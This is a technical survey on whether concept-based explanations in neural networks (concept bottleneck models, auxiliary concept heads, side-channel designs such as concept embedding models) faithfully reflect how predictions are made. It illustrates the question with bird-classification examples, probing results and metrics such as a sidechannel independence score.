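# Are Concept-Based Explanations Faithful When the Prediction Can Bypass the Concepts?

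## Concept models and what a faithful concept explanation is

A concept-based model is a neural network that outputs a prediction together with scores for concepts, which are properties that people can name. For a photograph of a bird, it might output the species "black-billed cuckoo" and three concept scores: curved beak 0.94, brown wings 0.91, white belly 0.88. These scores are the reason for the prediction only if the network computes the species from them, so that a different beak score could lead to a different species. A network can also identify the cuckoo from its overall look and compute the scores separately. Its output would look the same, and most readers would still take the scores as the reason for the species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that researchers cannot distinguish these cases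 using the two figures they usually report, accuracy on the species and accuracy on the concepts.

A concept, written c, is a property that people can name and label, such as "has a red wing". Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, add that concepts recur across many examples and bear on the task. The concept encoder is the part of the network that computes the concept scores, written ĉ, from the input x. Scores may be probabilities or logits, which are unbounded numbers that a sigmoid function turns into probabilities. The task predictor is the part that computes the final label y. During training, a task loss penalises wrong labels and a concept loss penalises wrong concept scores. A common objective adds the two:

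total loss = task loss + λ · concept loss

The weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors. Developers can also train the two parts separately or one after the other. Whether y depends on ĉ is determined by how the model's parts are connected, and no term in the sum measures it.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the best-known type of concept model, which predicts concepts first and then uses them to predict the label. Kumar and colleagues had done this for faces in 2009, and Lampert and colleagues for animals the same year, but networks that went straight from pixels to labels soon became more accurate than both. Koh and colleagues revived the approach by taking an ordinary network, resizing one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and adding a concept loss on that layer. They tested it on photographs of birds and on knee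 x-rays, where the label is the severity of arthritis and the ten concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

The birds came from CUB, a set of 11,788 images of 200 species. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues collected 312 yes-or-no attributes for these images, mostly describing the colour, pattern or shape of a body part. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the attributes and used a majority vote to give all images of a species the same concept labels. This version became the standard benchmark.

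The new models did slightly better than an ordinary network on the x-rays but worse on CUB, where the best of them had an error of 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

In return, the concept layer allowed intervention, which means replacing a concept score with a chosen value, usually the true one, and recomputing the prediction. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates this with an animal classifier that outputs "carnivore 0.9, two-legged 0.9, claws 0.8" and therefore predicts "T-Rex". A person who can see that the animal is not two-legged sets that score to 0, and the label changes to "cat". In the x-ray task, Koh and colleagues corrected two concepts per image and cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale of 0 to 3.

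An intervention changes a number inside the model, so its effect shows only how the model behaves. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Raising the "swelling" score can raise the predicted severity, even though making a real knee swell would not cause arthritis.

### Four ways to connect the concepts to the label

In a strict bottleneck, the task predictor receives the concept scores and nothing else:

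ĉ = g(x), y = f(ĉ)

In a strict bottleneck, the input affects the label only through the concept scores (x → ĉ → y), so two photographs with identical scores must get the same label, whatever else they show. *Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, 2026) builds such a model for lung scans. It computes the probability that a nodule is malignant using only six concept probabilities, including those for spiculation (a spiky outline) and texture. Even in a strict bottleneck, soft (continuous) scores can carry more information than the concept's true label contains, which researchers call leakage. Hard scores, which are rounded to 0 or 1, leave much less room for it.

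An auxiliary concept head hangs the concepts off to one side. The network computes shared features h from the input, and both outputs read those features:

h = e(x), ĉ = q(h), y = f(h)

Here the model predicts the label through x → h → y without using the concept scores ĉ, so editing a concept score leaves the label unchanged, as Koh and colleagues note. The concept loss may still shape h during training. They trained such a model on CUB as a comparison. Its 16.2% error was lower than that of any of their bottleneck models, but they set it aside because it did not allow interventions.

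The other two designs still use the concept scores to predict the label, but they add another path to the label that bypasses the scores, usually because the set of concepts is incomplete.

### Incomplete concept sets

A strict bottleneck can predict only as well as its list of concepts allows, at least if the concept scores carry no other information. Havasi and colleagues describe a classifier for cats and dogs whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so the true concept values cannot separate them, even though the animals are easy to tell apart in a photograph.

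Information theory puts a number on this gap. The mutual information between two quantities is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, usually in bits. The conditional version, I(Y;X|C), is the amount by which seeing the input X reduces uncertainty about the label Y for someone who already knows the concepts C:

I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)

where H stands for the uncertainty that remains. Suppose that half the photographs show cats and half show dogs, all with fur and a tail. Knowing the two concepts leaves the species a coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty. Seeing the photograph removes it. So I(Y;X|C) is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and a task predictor that reads only the true concepts will be right half the time, however well anyone trains it. Add a third concept that holds for cats and not for dogs, say "vertical pupils", and the quantity falls to zero. The set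 is then complete: the photograph holds nothing more about the label than the concepts already give.

The term "complete" comes from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which measured completeness by how accurately one can recover a model's predictions from concept scores alone. Havasi and colleagues preferred the information-based condition because concepts can score well on the accuracy measure without capturing everything relevant in the input.

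Most concept sets are probably incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that labels are expensive and that nobody can list every concept a task will need in advance. For example, a set without "scales" makes reptiles hard to classify. Missing concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, a bottleneck model trained to keep leakage low reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled units, trained with an extra penalty for wrong labels after interventions, reached 73.3%.

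Whether the full CUB concept set is complete depends on which labels are used. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) treats the 112 concepts as a complete description of the task. This is correct for species-wide labels, because each species has its own pattern of concepts. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete because the labels annotators recorded for an individual photograph often include only part of that pattern.

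### Side channels and concept embeddings

A side channel fills the gap by giving the task predictor extra features z alongside the scores:

ĉ = g(x), z = ψ(x), y = f(ĉ, z)

Now two routes lead to the label, x → ĉ → y and x → z → y. Papers also call the second one a residual, a bypass or a sidepath. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, write the whole family in one formula:

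p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z)

where the sum runs over all values of c and z. The first factor is the concept encoder, the second computes the side channel and the third is the task predictor. Nothing in the formula requires the third factor to vary with c. Debot and Marra's own example of a concept explanation is "cat", because of whiskers and a tail; in the extreme case they describe, the task predictor takes everything from z, and the whiskers and tail have no effect on the answer.

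Even in less extreme cases, interventions become harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a side channel prevents someone from cleanly changing a single concept, because the extra features may also encode that concept. For example, someone can set "curved beak" to 0 while z still encodes the shape of the beak.

The concept embedding model, or CEM, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2022, has no separate extra input, and its second route is easier to miss. For each concept i the network computes two vectors from the image, vᵢ⁺ for "present" and vᵢ⁻ for "absent". It derives the score ĉᵢ from the pair and then uses the score to mix them:

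vᵢ = ĉᵢ vᵢ⁺ + (1 − ĉᵢ) vᵢ⁻, y = f(v₁, …, vₖ)

The user sees the score ĉᵢ, while the task predictor receives vᵢ, a mixture of vᵢ⁺ and vᵢ⁻ weighted by that score. If the score is 0.1 and an expert knows that the concept is present, the expert sets it to 1, which changes the mixture from one part vᵢ⁺ and nine parts vᵢ⁻ to pure vᵢ⁺. The score can therefore influence the label as a mixing weight. But the image also determines the vectors themselves, so two photographs with identical scores can produce different vectors and different species predictions, even after an expert has corrected every concept. Debot and Marra therefore classify the CEM as a side-channel model in which z consists of all the vector pairs. The CEM's designers stress that these pairs differ from ordinary side channels because each belongs to a named concept and is trained by the concept loss.

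### Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness

A concept list can be good in three ways that people often confuse, and it can have any one of these qualities without the other two. Concept accuracy is agreement between the scores and the concept labels. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) recommends using "plausibility" to mean how convincing people find an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction. For a concept list, this means that the prediction depends on the scores as shown.

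Saralajew and colleagues observe that all images of a species in CUB share the same concept labels, so a model that identifies the species correctly can look up its concepts in a table and score 100% on concept accuracy. Concepts looked up after the prediction cannot be the reason for it. The list may not even be convincing, because the table gives the colour of the bird's legs even when a branch hides them, and the benchmark counts this as correct.

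Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate plausibility without faithfulness with a text generator that developers attach to a finished model and train on explanations written by people. Suppose the model mistakes a straight-beaked bird for a cuckoo and the generator outputs "because of its curved beak". A birder would expect that explanation for a cuckoo, but it is false of this bird and played no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who reads an explanation of a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They want tests of faithfulness to exclude human ratings and correct answers, because a faithful explanation of a bad prediction may well look bad.

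Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* how an explanation can be faithful without its concept scores being accurate. They study models that freeze a trained network and convert its internal activations into concept scores. The label can still come out right when random weights replace that conversion. If the activations vary along only m directions, then m or more random combinations of them generally preserve all the information. Under some further assumptions, including a linear final layer, a task predictor can then reconstruct the activations exactly and reproduce the original network's output. Every label then depends only on the scores, even though the score that the user sees as "yellow belly" has nothing to do with bellies. Schmalwasser and colleagues call such a model unfaithful because they use the word for a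 match between scores and true concepts, which is closer to concept accuracy.

The cuckoo's list of concepts can serve as the reason for the prediction only if the prediction depends on those concepts and the model scores them accurately. Even these two conditions may not be enough. Saralajew and colleagues note that a network may compute an accurate "curved beak" score from cues to the species elsewhere in the image. The task predictor then learns to treat that score as evidence of species. A person who inspects the beak and corrects the score therefore changes the predictor's evidence of species, when they meant to correct only the description of the beak.

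Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a perfectly faithful explanation would probably never be found, and they warned that a claim that a design is "inherently interpretable" still needs testing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One such test measures whether the features an explanation picks out are enough to support the prediction, and another measures whether removing them weakens it. Their proof concerns input features, but the same disagreement exists for concepts. In a model with a side channel, correcting "curved beak" may well change the predicted species, even though the concept scores together are far from enough to determine it. Debot and Marra apply the stricter standard of sufficiency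 and want models to rely on the side channel as little as possible. Espinosa Zarlenga treats a model's response to interventions as the working test of whether it uses its concepts, and considers a partial explanation useful.

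## How a model can learn concepts from an auxiliary loss and not use them

A model with an auxiliary concept head fails the intervention test by construction, because its task predictor takes the shared features h as input, not the concept scores ĉ. The model can still train on the same sum of losses as a strict bottleneck, and its concept scores can be just as accurate.

### One training step

Write θ for the weights that compute h, φ for the weights of the concept head and ψ for the weights of the task predictor. The loss on one labelled image is

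L = L_task(f(h), y) + λ · L_concept(q(h), c)

A training step moves each weight against its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Each group of weights has its own gradient:

task predictor: ∂L/∂ψ = ∂L_task/∂ψ

concept head: ∂L/∂φ = λ · ∂L_concept/∂φ

shared features: ∂L/∂θ = (∂L_task/∂h + λ · ∂L_concept/∂h) · ∂h/∂θ

The concept loss does not contribute to the task predictor's gradient, so the task predictor's weights change only in response to label errors. Both losses update the shared weights. Doubling λ doubles the concept loss's contribution to the gradient at h, and h may come to represent beaks more clearly and perhaps something else less clearly. The task predictor then adapts to the new h in whatever way reduces label errors. But ĉ is not an input to f, so the derivative of the prediction with respect to ĉ is zero throughout training, whatever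 the value of λ.

The concepts could still be relevant to the prediction, because the task predictor might rely on the same beak features in h as the concept head. The user could then learn something true about the prediction from the concept list, even though editing the list would not change the prediction. The architecture allows this overlap, but the concept loss does not guarantee it.

### Two signals that usually agree

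Suppose that every photograph contains two binary signals, c and u, which agree in 90% of cases, and that the label y always equals u. Let c be "curved beak" and u be "long tail", and let the label "cuckoo" apply to exactly the long-tailed birds. A thousand photographs might divide like this:

| | long tail (cuckoo) | short tail (not a cuckoo) |
|---|---|---|
| curved beak | 450 | 50 |
| straight beak | 50 | 450 |

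Suppose h holds one feature for each signal. The concept head reads c, the task predictor reads u, and both are always right. Both losses are then zero, so this network is optimal for every λ. Raising λ from 0.1 to 100 only multiplies a concept loss that is already zero.

Changing ĉ changes no prediction, and neither does changing the beak feature inside h. But a user who sees "curved beak" next to "cuckoo" will probably take the beak as the reason, especially since inferring the label from the beak gives the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 photographs. The only visible hint that the model doesn't use the beak is in the other 100, where the signals disagree and the model correctly labels straight-beaked birds as cuckoos and curved-beaked birds as not cuckoos.

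A strict bottleneck with accurate hard scores for this one concept would be right only 90% of the time, but all its predictions would depend on the beak. Someone who compared the two models on accuracy alone would choose the one with the auxiliary head.

### Decodable information and used information

Researchers who study language models train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a network's internal features. If the probe succeeds, they call the property decodable. Many studies took this as evidence that the network relied on the property. An auxiliary concept head is a probe whose errors also train the network. Its accuracy is weaker evidence of use than an ordinary probe's, because training has shaped the features to make it succeed.

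Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network's features can encode information that does not help with its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using a version of the data in which every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from the features of one such network 82.79% of the time, compared with 82.93% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random vectors instead, both figures fell to about 63%, which is still above chance.

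They also made up strings of letters where the answer depended only on the first letter, and inserted an irrelevant letter into half of the strings at random. Probes could detect the inserted letter well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, so a network may keep useless information mainly because it has spare capacity. The shared features of an image classifier usually have more than enough capacity to encode a hundred concepts that the task predictor doesn't use.

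Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by deleting that property from the model's features. They trained a linear probe to predict the property from the features of BERT, a language model, and removed the directions that the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes on the remaining features until no probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common class. They then passed what remained to the model's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

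A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but the model apparently did not use this information at this stage. Deleting it left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Deleting part-of-speech information cut that accuracy from 94% to 62%, while the random control cut it only to 90%. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much word prediction depended on it.

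Deletion can also mislead when properties are correlated. In the cuckoo example, deleting the beak until no probe can recover it requires deleting the tail too, because the tail alone predicts the beak 90% of the time. The task predictor, which reads only the tail, then drops to guessing, which would wrongly suggest that the model had used the beak. Elazar and colleagues anticipated the problem of correlated properties, so as a check they gave the true property back to the model and retrained its last layer. Here, that check would bring accuracy back to 90%, and most people would take this as confirmation that the model had used the beak.

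Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that even the first deletion of a concept can damage the features needed for the task. Under certain conditions on the examples closest to the decision boundary, a probe for the concept puts some weight on task features, even if the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. They tested this on classifiers trained to ignore a concept. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences without using negation words. Deleting "negation" from its features reduced it to guessing at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction they tried, except zero.

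Conversely, Kumar and colleagues proved that a task classifier may put weight on a correlated concept it does not need. A real network trained on the cuckoo data could therefore use mostly the tail and a little of the beak, and its accuracy figures would look the same.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the original experiments and found that random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion in two of them. For grammatical relations between words, word-prediction accuracy fell to 9% after targeted deletion and 5% after random deletion, so the drop is not evidence that BERT uses grammar. Two later methods, which remove one direction per class instead of hundreds in total, left accuracy at 79% and 87%, while their random controls stayed near 94%. BERT probably does use grammatical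 relations, but much less than the original drop suggested.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which adds concept layers to text classifiers, notes that measures of how concentrated or redundant the concepts are cannot show whether the prediction depends on them. Its main functional test compares the effect of deleting chosen concept dimensions with that of deleting random ones. A large difference shows that the prediction relies on the chosen dimensions, but not that they represent the concepts they are named after.

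### What the concept loss can still do

A concept loss may still be useful when it cannot make the prediction depend on ĉ. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes auxiliary tasks as a way to learn shared features that help the main task, and adds that nobody can yet predict which auxiliary tasks will help. On CUB, the concept loss seems to have helped. Koh and colleagues trained an auxiliary-head model that made fewer errors than an ordinary network, although its predictions did not use the concept scores.

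There is also a theoretical reason to expect the concept loss to make use more likely, meaning use of the features behind the scores. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, studied small networks that learn an auxiliary task and a main task together. Of all the networks that fit the training data, they considered the one with the smallest weights, which approximates what gradient training tends to find. In a simple linear network, this is also the one that minimises

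Σ √(a² + m²)

where the sum runs over the features, and a and m are the weights that the auxiliary task and the main task put on each feature. Suppose that the concept task puts a weight of 1 on the beak. If the main task puts its own weight of 1 on the beak too, the total is √2, or about 1.41. If it puts that weight on the tail, the total is 1 + 1 = 2. The network therefore prefers to reuse the feature that the concept task already needs.

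In the cuckoo example, this preference makes no difference, because the beak gives the wrong label for 100 photographs and a network that fits all the data has to use the tail. But suppose that all 1,000 photographs have concept labels and only 20 have species labels. The chance that beak and tail agree in all 20 is about 12%. If they do, both signals fit the species labels, and the preference for sharing leads the network to use the beak. The concept loss has then made the model rely on the concept, and the model will mislabel about 10% of new birds. If the species had depended on the beak, the same preference would have improved accuracy.

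Lippl and Lindsey confirmed the benefit in simulations where the two tasks shared features. But in networks with a nonlinear layer, joint training did not help when the features were similar but not identical. A concept loss for beaks may therefore do little for a task that depends on a slightly different aspect of the beak. The theory also does not guarantee a benefit for a large image classifier with plenty of species labels, which is the usual situation.

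Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*. As one of several baselines, they fine-tuned an ordinary trained network with an auxiliary concept head. Editing the head's output would not have changed the label, so they edited the features instead. For each set of corrected concept values, they searched for features close to the original h from which a probe would predict those values. They then recomputed the label from the edited features.

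On synthetic data, the concept loss made the concepts easier to decode. The concept AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, rose from 0.716 to 0.784. The label AUROC hardly changed, rising from 0.686 to 0.687. Correcting the concepts helped no more after the fine-tuning than before, and it helped less than before when the concept set was incomplete. On chest x-rays, the concept AUROC rose from 0.743 to 0.748, while the label AUROC fell from 0.789 to 0.785.

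The cuckoo example would lead us to expect this, since the smallest edit that changes the beak leaves the tail alone. The evidence is not conclusive, because a poorly chosen edit could miss beak features that the task predictor uses. But Laguna and colleagues got much stronger responses from the same kind of edit after fine-tuning without a concept loss, so the editing method can work.

### What developers of such systems have tested

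In *ConceptCoder*, Rahman, Tong and Le (2026) fine-tuned nine open language models to reason about computer code, using concepts such as "memory allocation" and "null check" that a program-analysis tool could label automatically. Their system allows a comparison between a sequential variant, whose task head receives the concept predictions, and a parallel variant, whose concept head is auxiliary. They kept whichever variant performed better on each task.

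With the sequential variant, the average F1 score for finding security vulnerabilities, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of vulnerabilities the model catches, rose from 66.32 to 72.15. With the parallel variant, the average F1 for predicting whether a program will take a given branch rose from 85.27 to 86.50, but F1 for recognising the concepts themselves reached only 32.25. A model that predicts most branches correctly when its features predict the concepts so poorly is probably not basing its answers on those concepts.

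Another of their experiments casts doubt on the sequential variant too. They replaced the vulnerability concepts with ones with no obvious connection to vulnerabilities, such as loop heads and constant assignments. Averaged over the nine models, the replacements produced about three quarters of the original gain. Rahman and colleagues suggest that vulnerable and safe code differ somewhat in how often such statements occur. It is also possible that almost any statement-level labelling task improves the encoder, in which case much of the gain has little to do with reasoning from concepts.

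They tested accuracy, performance on new kinds of vulnerability, and robustness to misleading variable names. Robustness to misleading names improved a great deal for some models, rising from 11.91 to 27.09 for the smallest Qwen model. They also trained linear probes and found that the concepts had become easier to decode. But they never changed a concept score to see whether the answer changed. In the parallel variant the answer could not have changed, but in the sequential variant this test would have shown how much the concepts influence the answer.

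Medical imaging offers a method that does without a concept head altogether. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, wanted classifiers for diabetic eye disease to rely on microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. They pasted microaneurysms onto images of healthy retinas, pasted healthy tissue onto others, and found the direction in the network's features that separated the two sets. Their method, LCRReg, then penalises features that point away from this direction:

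concept loss = 1 − cos(h, h_C)

where h_C is the part of h that lies along the concept directions. The angle between h and h_C has a cosine of 1 when h lies entirely along them.

With one concept, a loss of zero would put h on a single line, so the task predictor would receive only one number, much as it would with a bottleneck. But the loss doesn't tie a position on the line to the presence of microaneurysms, so the network could change h's position in response to something else. Corbetta and colleagues got their best results by computing the direction once, at the start of training, so the direction might no longer represent microaneurysms by the end.

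To test for shortcuts, they added artificial marks to the training images that gave away the diagnosis, and then swapped the marks in the test images. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, for which guessing gives 50%. A model that follows the marks will score below that:

| Network | Swapped marks, ordinary training | Swapped marks, with LCRReg | No marks, ordinary training | No marks, with LCRReg |
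|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 14.8% | 31.5% | 75.3% | 80.1% |
| ResNet152 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 43.7% | 65.7% | 88.9% | 85.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 18.0% | 49.1% | 79.7% | 66.3% |

All four networks relied less on the marks, but no individual improvement was statistically significant, and three of the four still scored below 50%. InceptionV3 also became much worse on images without marks, so part of its improvement may come from relying less on every cue. On five datasets from other sources without artificial marks, average balanced accuracy rose only from 57.17% to 58.31%.

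These experiments test only whether the model uses the marks, so they don't establish whether it uses the concept. A model that stops relying on a mark may instead rely on microaneurysms or on any other feature of a diseased eye. The images with pasted microaneurysms could be used to test this directly, by checking whether adding the lesions to a healthy retina changes the diagnosis while adding healthy tissue does not.

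In an earlier design, coop-CBM, the auxiliary loss is a label loss rather than a concept loss. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), who introduced the model in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, considered predicting labels and concepts side by side but, like Koh and colleagues, rejected this as a final design because it rules out interventions. They kept a side-by-side label head only as a training aid. Its loss shapes the features from which the network computes its concepts, and a separate task predictor computes the final label from the concept scores.

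On CUB, coop-CBM reached 83.6% accuracy, against 82.3% for an ordinary network and 80.1% for a bottleneck trained on the concept and task losses together. Adding a loss that pulls apart the features of images that differ in a concept raised coop-CBM's accuracy to 84.1%. In another test, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou gave most birds of a species the same background colour during training and weakened this pattern in the test images. Accuracy fell to 27.7% for the ordinary network and 36.2% for coop-CBM with the added loss.

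Replacing coop-CBM's concept scores with their true values made its label predictions more accurate, as it should if the labels depend on the scores. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 at test time, to check for leakage, reduced the basic coop-CBM's accuracy only from 83.6% to 83.0%.

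## Side channels that carry information past the concept scores

A model with a side channel, unlike one with an auxiliary concept head, can change its label when someone edits a concept score. Whether it does depends on how heavily training has led the task predictor to rely on the extra features z. Debot and Marra's general formula, p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z), can be worked through for a model with one concept, "curved beak", and a side channel that is either on or off. Suppose that after training the task predictor assigns these probabilities to "cuckoo":

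| | side channel on | side channel off |
|---|---|---|
| curved beak | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| straight beak | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Suppose that, for a photograph of a cuckoo, the model assigns probability 0.9 to a curved beak and 0.95 to the side channel being on. Weighting the four cells by these probabilities gives 0.90 for "cuckoo". If an expert sets the beak to straight, the result falls to 0.81, so the beak score has some influence on the prediction but the label stays the same.

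Many side-channel models compute single values for ĉ and z instead of probabilities. The sum then has one term, so the formula reduces to y = f(ĉ, z).

### What z is in each design

| Design | What z contains | What the task predictor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual or hybrid model | a vector of unlabelled features | reads it alongside the concept scores |
| Hybrid post-hoc model | one number per class | adds it to the score that the concepts give that class |
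| Unsupervised extra concepts | unlabelled units, plus a weight for every unit, labelled or not | multiplies each unit by its weight and adds up the results |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | two vectors per concept | mixes each pair according to the concept score |
| Concept Memory Reasoner | a choice of one rule from a learned list | applies that rule to the concepts |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | a new logic rule for each image | applies that rule to the concepts |

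The residual model is the simplest of these, and its side channel can be much wider than its list of concepts. In one comparison, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave a hybrid model as many units as a CEM with 28 concepts and 16 units per concept, which left 420 unlabelled units next to 28 labelled ones. In hybrid models trained on CUB and on a set of celebrity faces, correcting concepts hardly improved accuracy, and setting them to wrong values hardly reduced it. These results suggest that the hybrid models' predictions depended little on their concept scores, even though those scores were about as accurate as the other models'.

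Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept the two routes apart. They froze a trained network, converted its features into concept scores and fitted a sparse linear predictor to those scores. In the hybrid version, they then froze this predictor too and trained a second linear predictor, the residual, to make up for what the concepts missed:

y = g(ĉ) + r(h)

where h stands for the frozen features. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was 52.0% with 170 concepts alone and 68.0% with the residual, close to the original model's 70.1%. On skin lesions, eight concepts alone already gave an AUROC of 0.947, and the residual raised it only to 0.962.

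Yuksekgonul and colleagues' users see the same concept weights with or without the residual, because the weights are frozen before the residual is trained.

The explanation therefore stays the same while the predictions change. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 68.0%, so the residual changed the label of at least 16% of the images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that it mostly changed wrong labels that the concept predictor had assigned with low confidence. These changes improve accuracy, but in each case the concepts support a different label from the one the user receives.

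The concept weights also barely limit what the combined model computes. The concept scores are a linear function of h, so g and r are both linear in the same features, and r can cancel any part of g. Only a penalty on large residual weights discourages this. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

They also tested whether people could repair such a model by editing its concepts. In each of ten tasks, one class always appeared with a misleading concept during training. For example, tables always appeared with dogs. Removing the misleading concept's weight and rescaling the others raised accuracy on the affected class from 65.6% to 75.0% without the residual, but only from 65.7% to 71.3% with it, probably because the residual still carried information about the removed concept. In a second experiment, 30 volunteers chose which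 concepts to remove from models with a richer set of concepts. Accuracy rose by 9.9 points without the residual and 9.4 points with it, so a residual does not always make editing much less effective.

When Laguna and colleagues added the same kind of residual to their own post-hoc models, accuracy rose slightly, but correcting the concepts helped no more than before. This is because r(h) does not contain ĉ, so a correction shifts the class scores by the same amount with or without the residual.

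Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, compared the unlabelled units to know-how that people use but cannot put into words. Their model computes

y = θ₁(x)·ĉ₁ + θ₂(x)·ĉ₂ + …

where the sum covers labelled and unlabelled units. On CUB, it had an error of 17.7% with 112 labelled and 144 unlabelled units, compared with 19.9% for a bottleneck model. With only 16 unlabelled units the error was 18.3%, so most of the improvement did not require a wide side channel.

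The weights θ may be as important a side channel as the extra units, because a network computes them from the image. "Curved beak" can count towards "cuckoo" in one photograph and against it in another. Even if a concept's score were always 0.5, the network could produce any prediction by setting that concept's weight to twice the desired output. Sawada and Nakamura's training penalty, which keeps the weights stable under small changes in the concepts, makes such behaviour less likely.

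In a CEM, the extra information is in the concept vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for "has white wings" on CUB and found separate clusters for birds with and without white wings. Within each cluster, the vectors for birds of the same species lay close together. They present this as a sign of rich, meaningful representations, but it also means the task predictor can infer the species from a vector labelled "has white wings". They suspect that such information is why CEMs tolerate a few wrong interventions. Saralajew and colleagues later measured how much of a CEM's accuracy on CUB its concept scores cannot reproduce.

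Rule selectors look more transparent because the task predictor only applies a logic rule to the concepts, but a user who reads the rule can't see why the side channel chose it. The Concept Memory Reasoner learns a list of rules, and its side channel picks one for each image. The Deep Concept Reasoner's side channel builds the rule itself by selecting which concepts matter and whether each should be present or absent. Debot and Marra imagine an image in which all five concepts are present and the rule requires all five. The label is correct, but it would also be correct if the rule required only the first two concepts, or none. If the rule requires none, the side channel alone determines the label.

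### A side channel that responds to corrections

In these designs, correcting the beak score leaves any old evidence about the beak in z. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by modelling the logits of the concepts and of (usually 20) unlabelled residual units as one Gaussian distribution. For a single concept, a correction moves the mean of a residual unit like this:

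new mean = old mean + (covariance / concept variance) · (corrected logit − predicted logit)

Suppose the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1. If an expert moves "curved beak" from a logit of −2 to 2, the residual unit's mean rises by 0.5 · 4 = 2. If that mean was −1, it becomes 1, and the corresponding probability rises from 27% to 73%.

This model does not fit Debot and Marra's formula, which treats c and z as independent given the image. To fit it, the formula would need a joint term, p(c,z|x), in place of p(c|x) · p(z|x). Marcou and colleagues want the residual units to depend on the concepts enough to respond to corrections, but not so much that they repeat the concepts. Someone who corrects the beak concept still cannot tell what else has changed, because the residual units have no names.

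### Switching the side channel off

To measure reliance on z, Debot and Marra run the same model in two modes. Default mode is ordinary prediction. Bottleneck mode replaces p(z|x) with a distribution that does not depend on the image:

p̄(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z) · p(y|c,z)

When p(z) replaces p(z|x) for the side channel z, only the concepts can carry information from the image to the label. One way to choose p(z) is to average p(z|x) over the training set. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the model predicts the same label with p(z) as with p(z|x).

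In the earlier model with one concept, suppose that 40% of the photographs show cuckoos. If the side channel is on with probability 0.95 for cuckoos and 0.05 for other birds, its average is 0.41. In bottleneck mode, the probability of "cuckoo" for the earlier photograph falls from 0.90 to 0.47, and it would be only 0.48 even if the beak were certain to be curved. Bottleneck mode therefore always predicts "not a cuckoo". This matches default mode on the 60% of photographs that show other birds, so the SIS is 60%.

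An SIS measured on a test set is an estimate, and Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to bound its error. For n independent inputs, the probability that the estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most

2 · exp(−2nε²)

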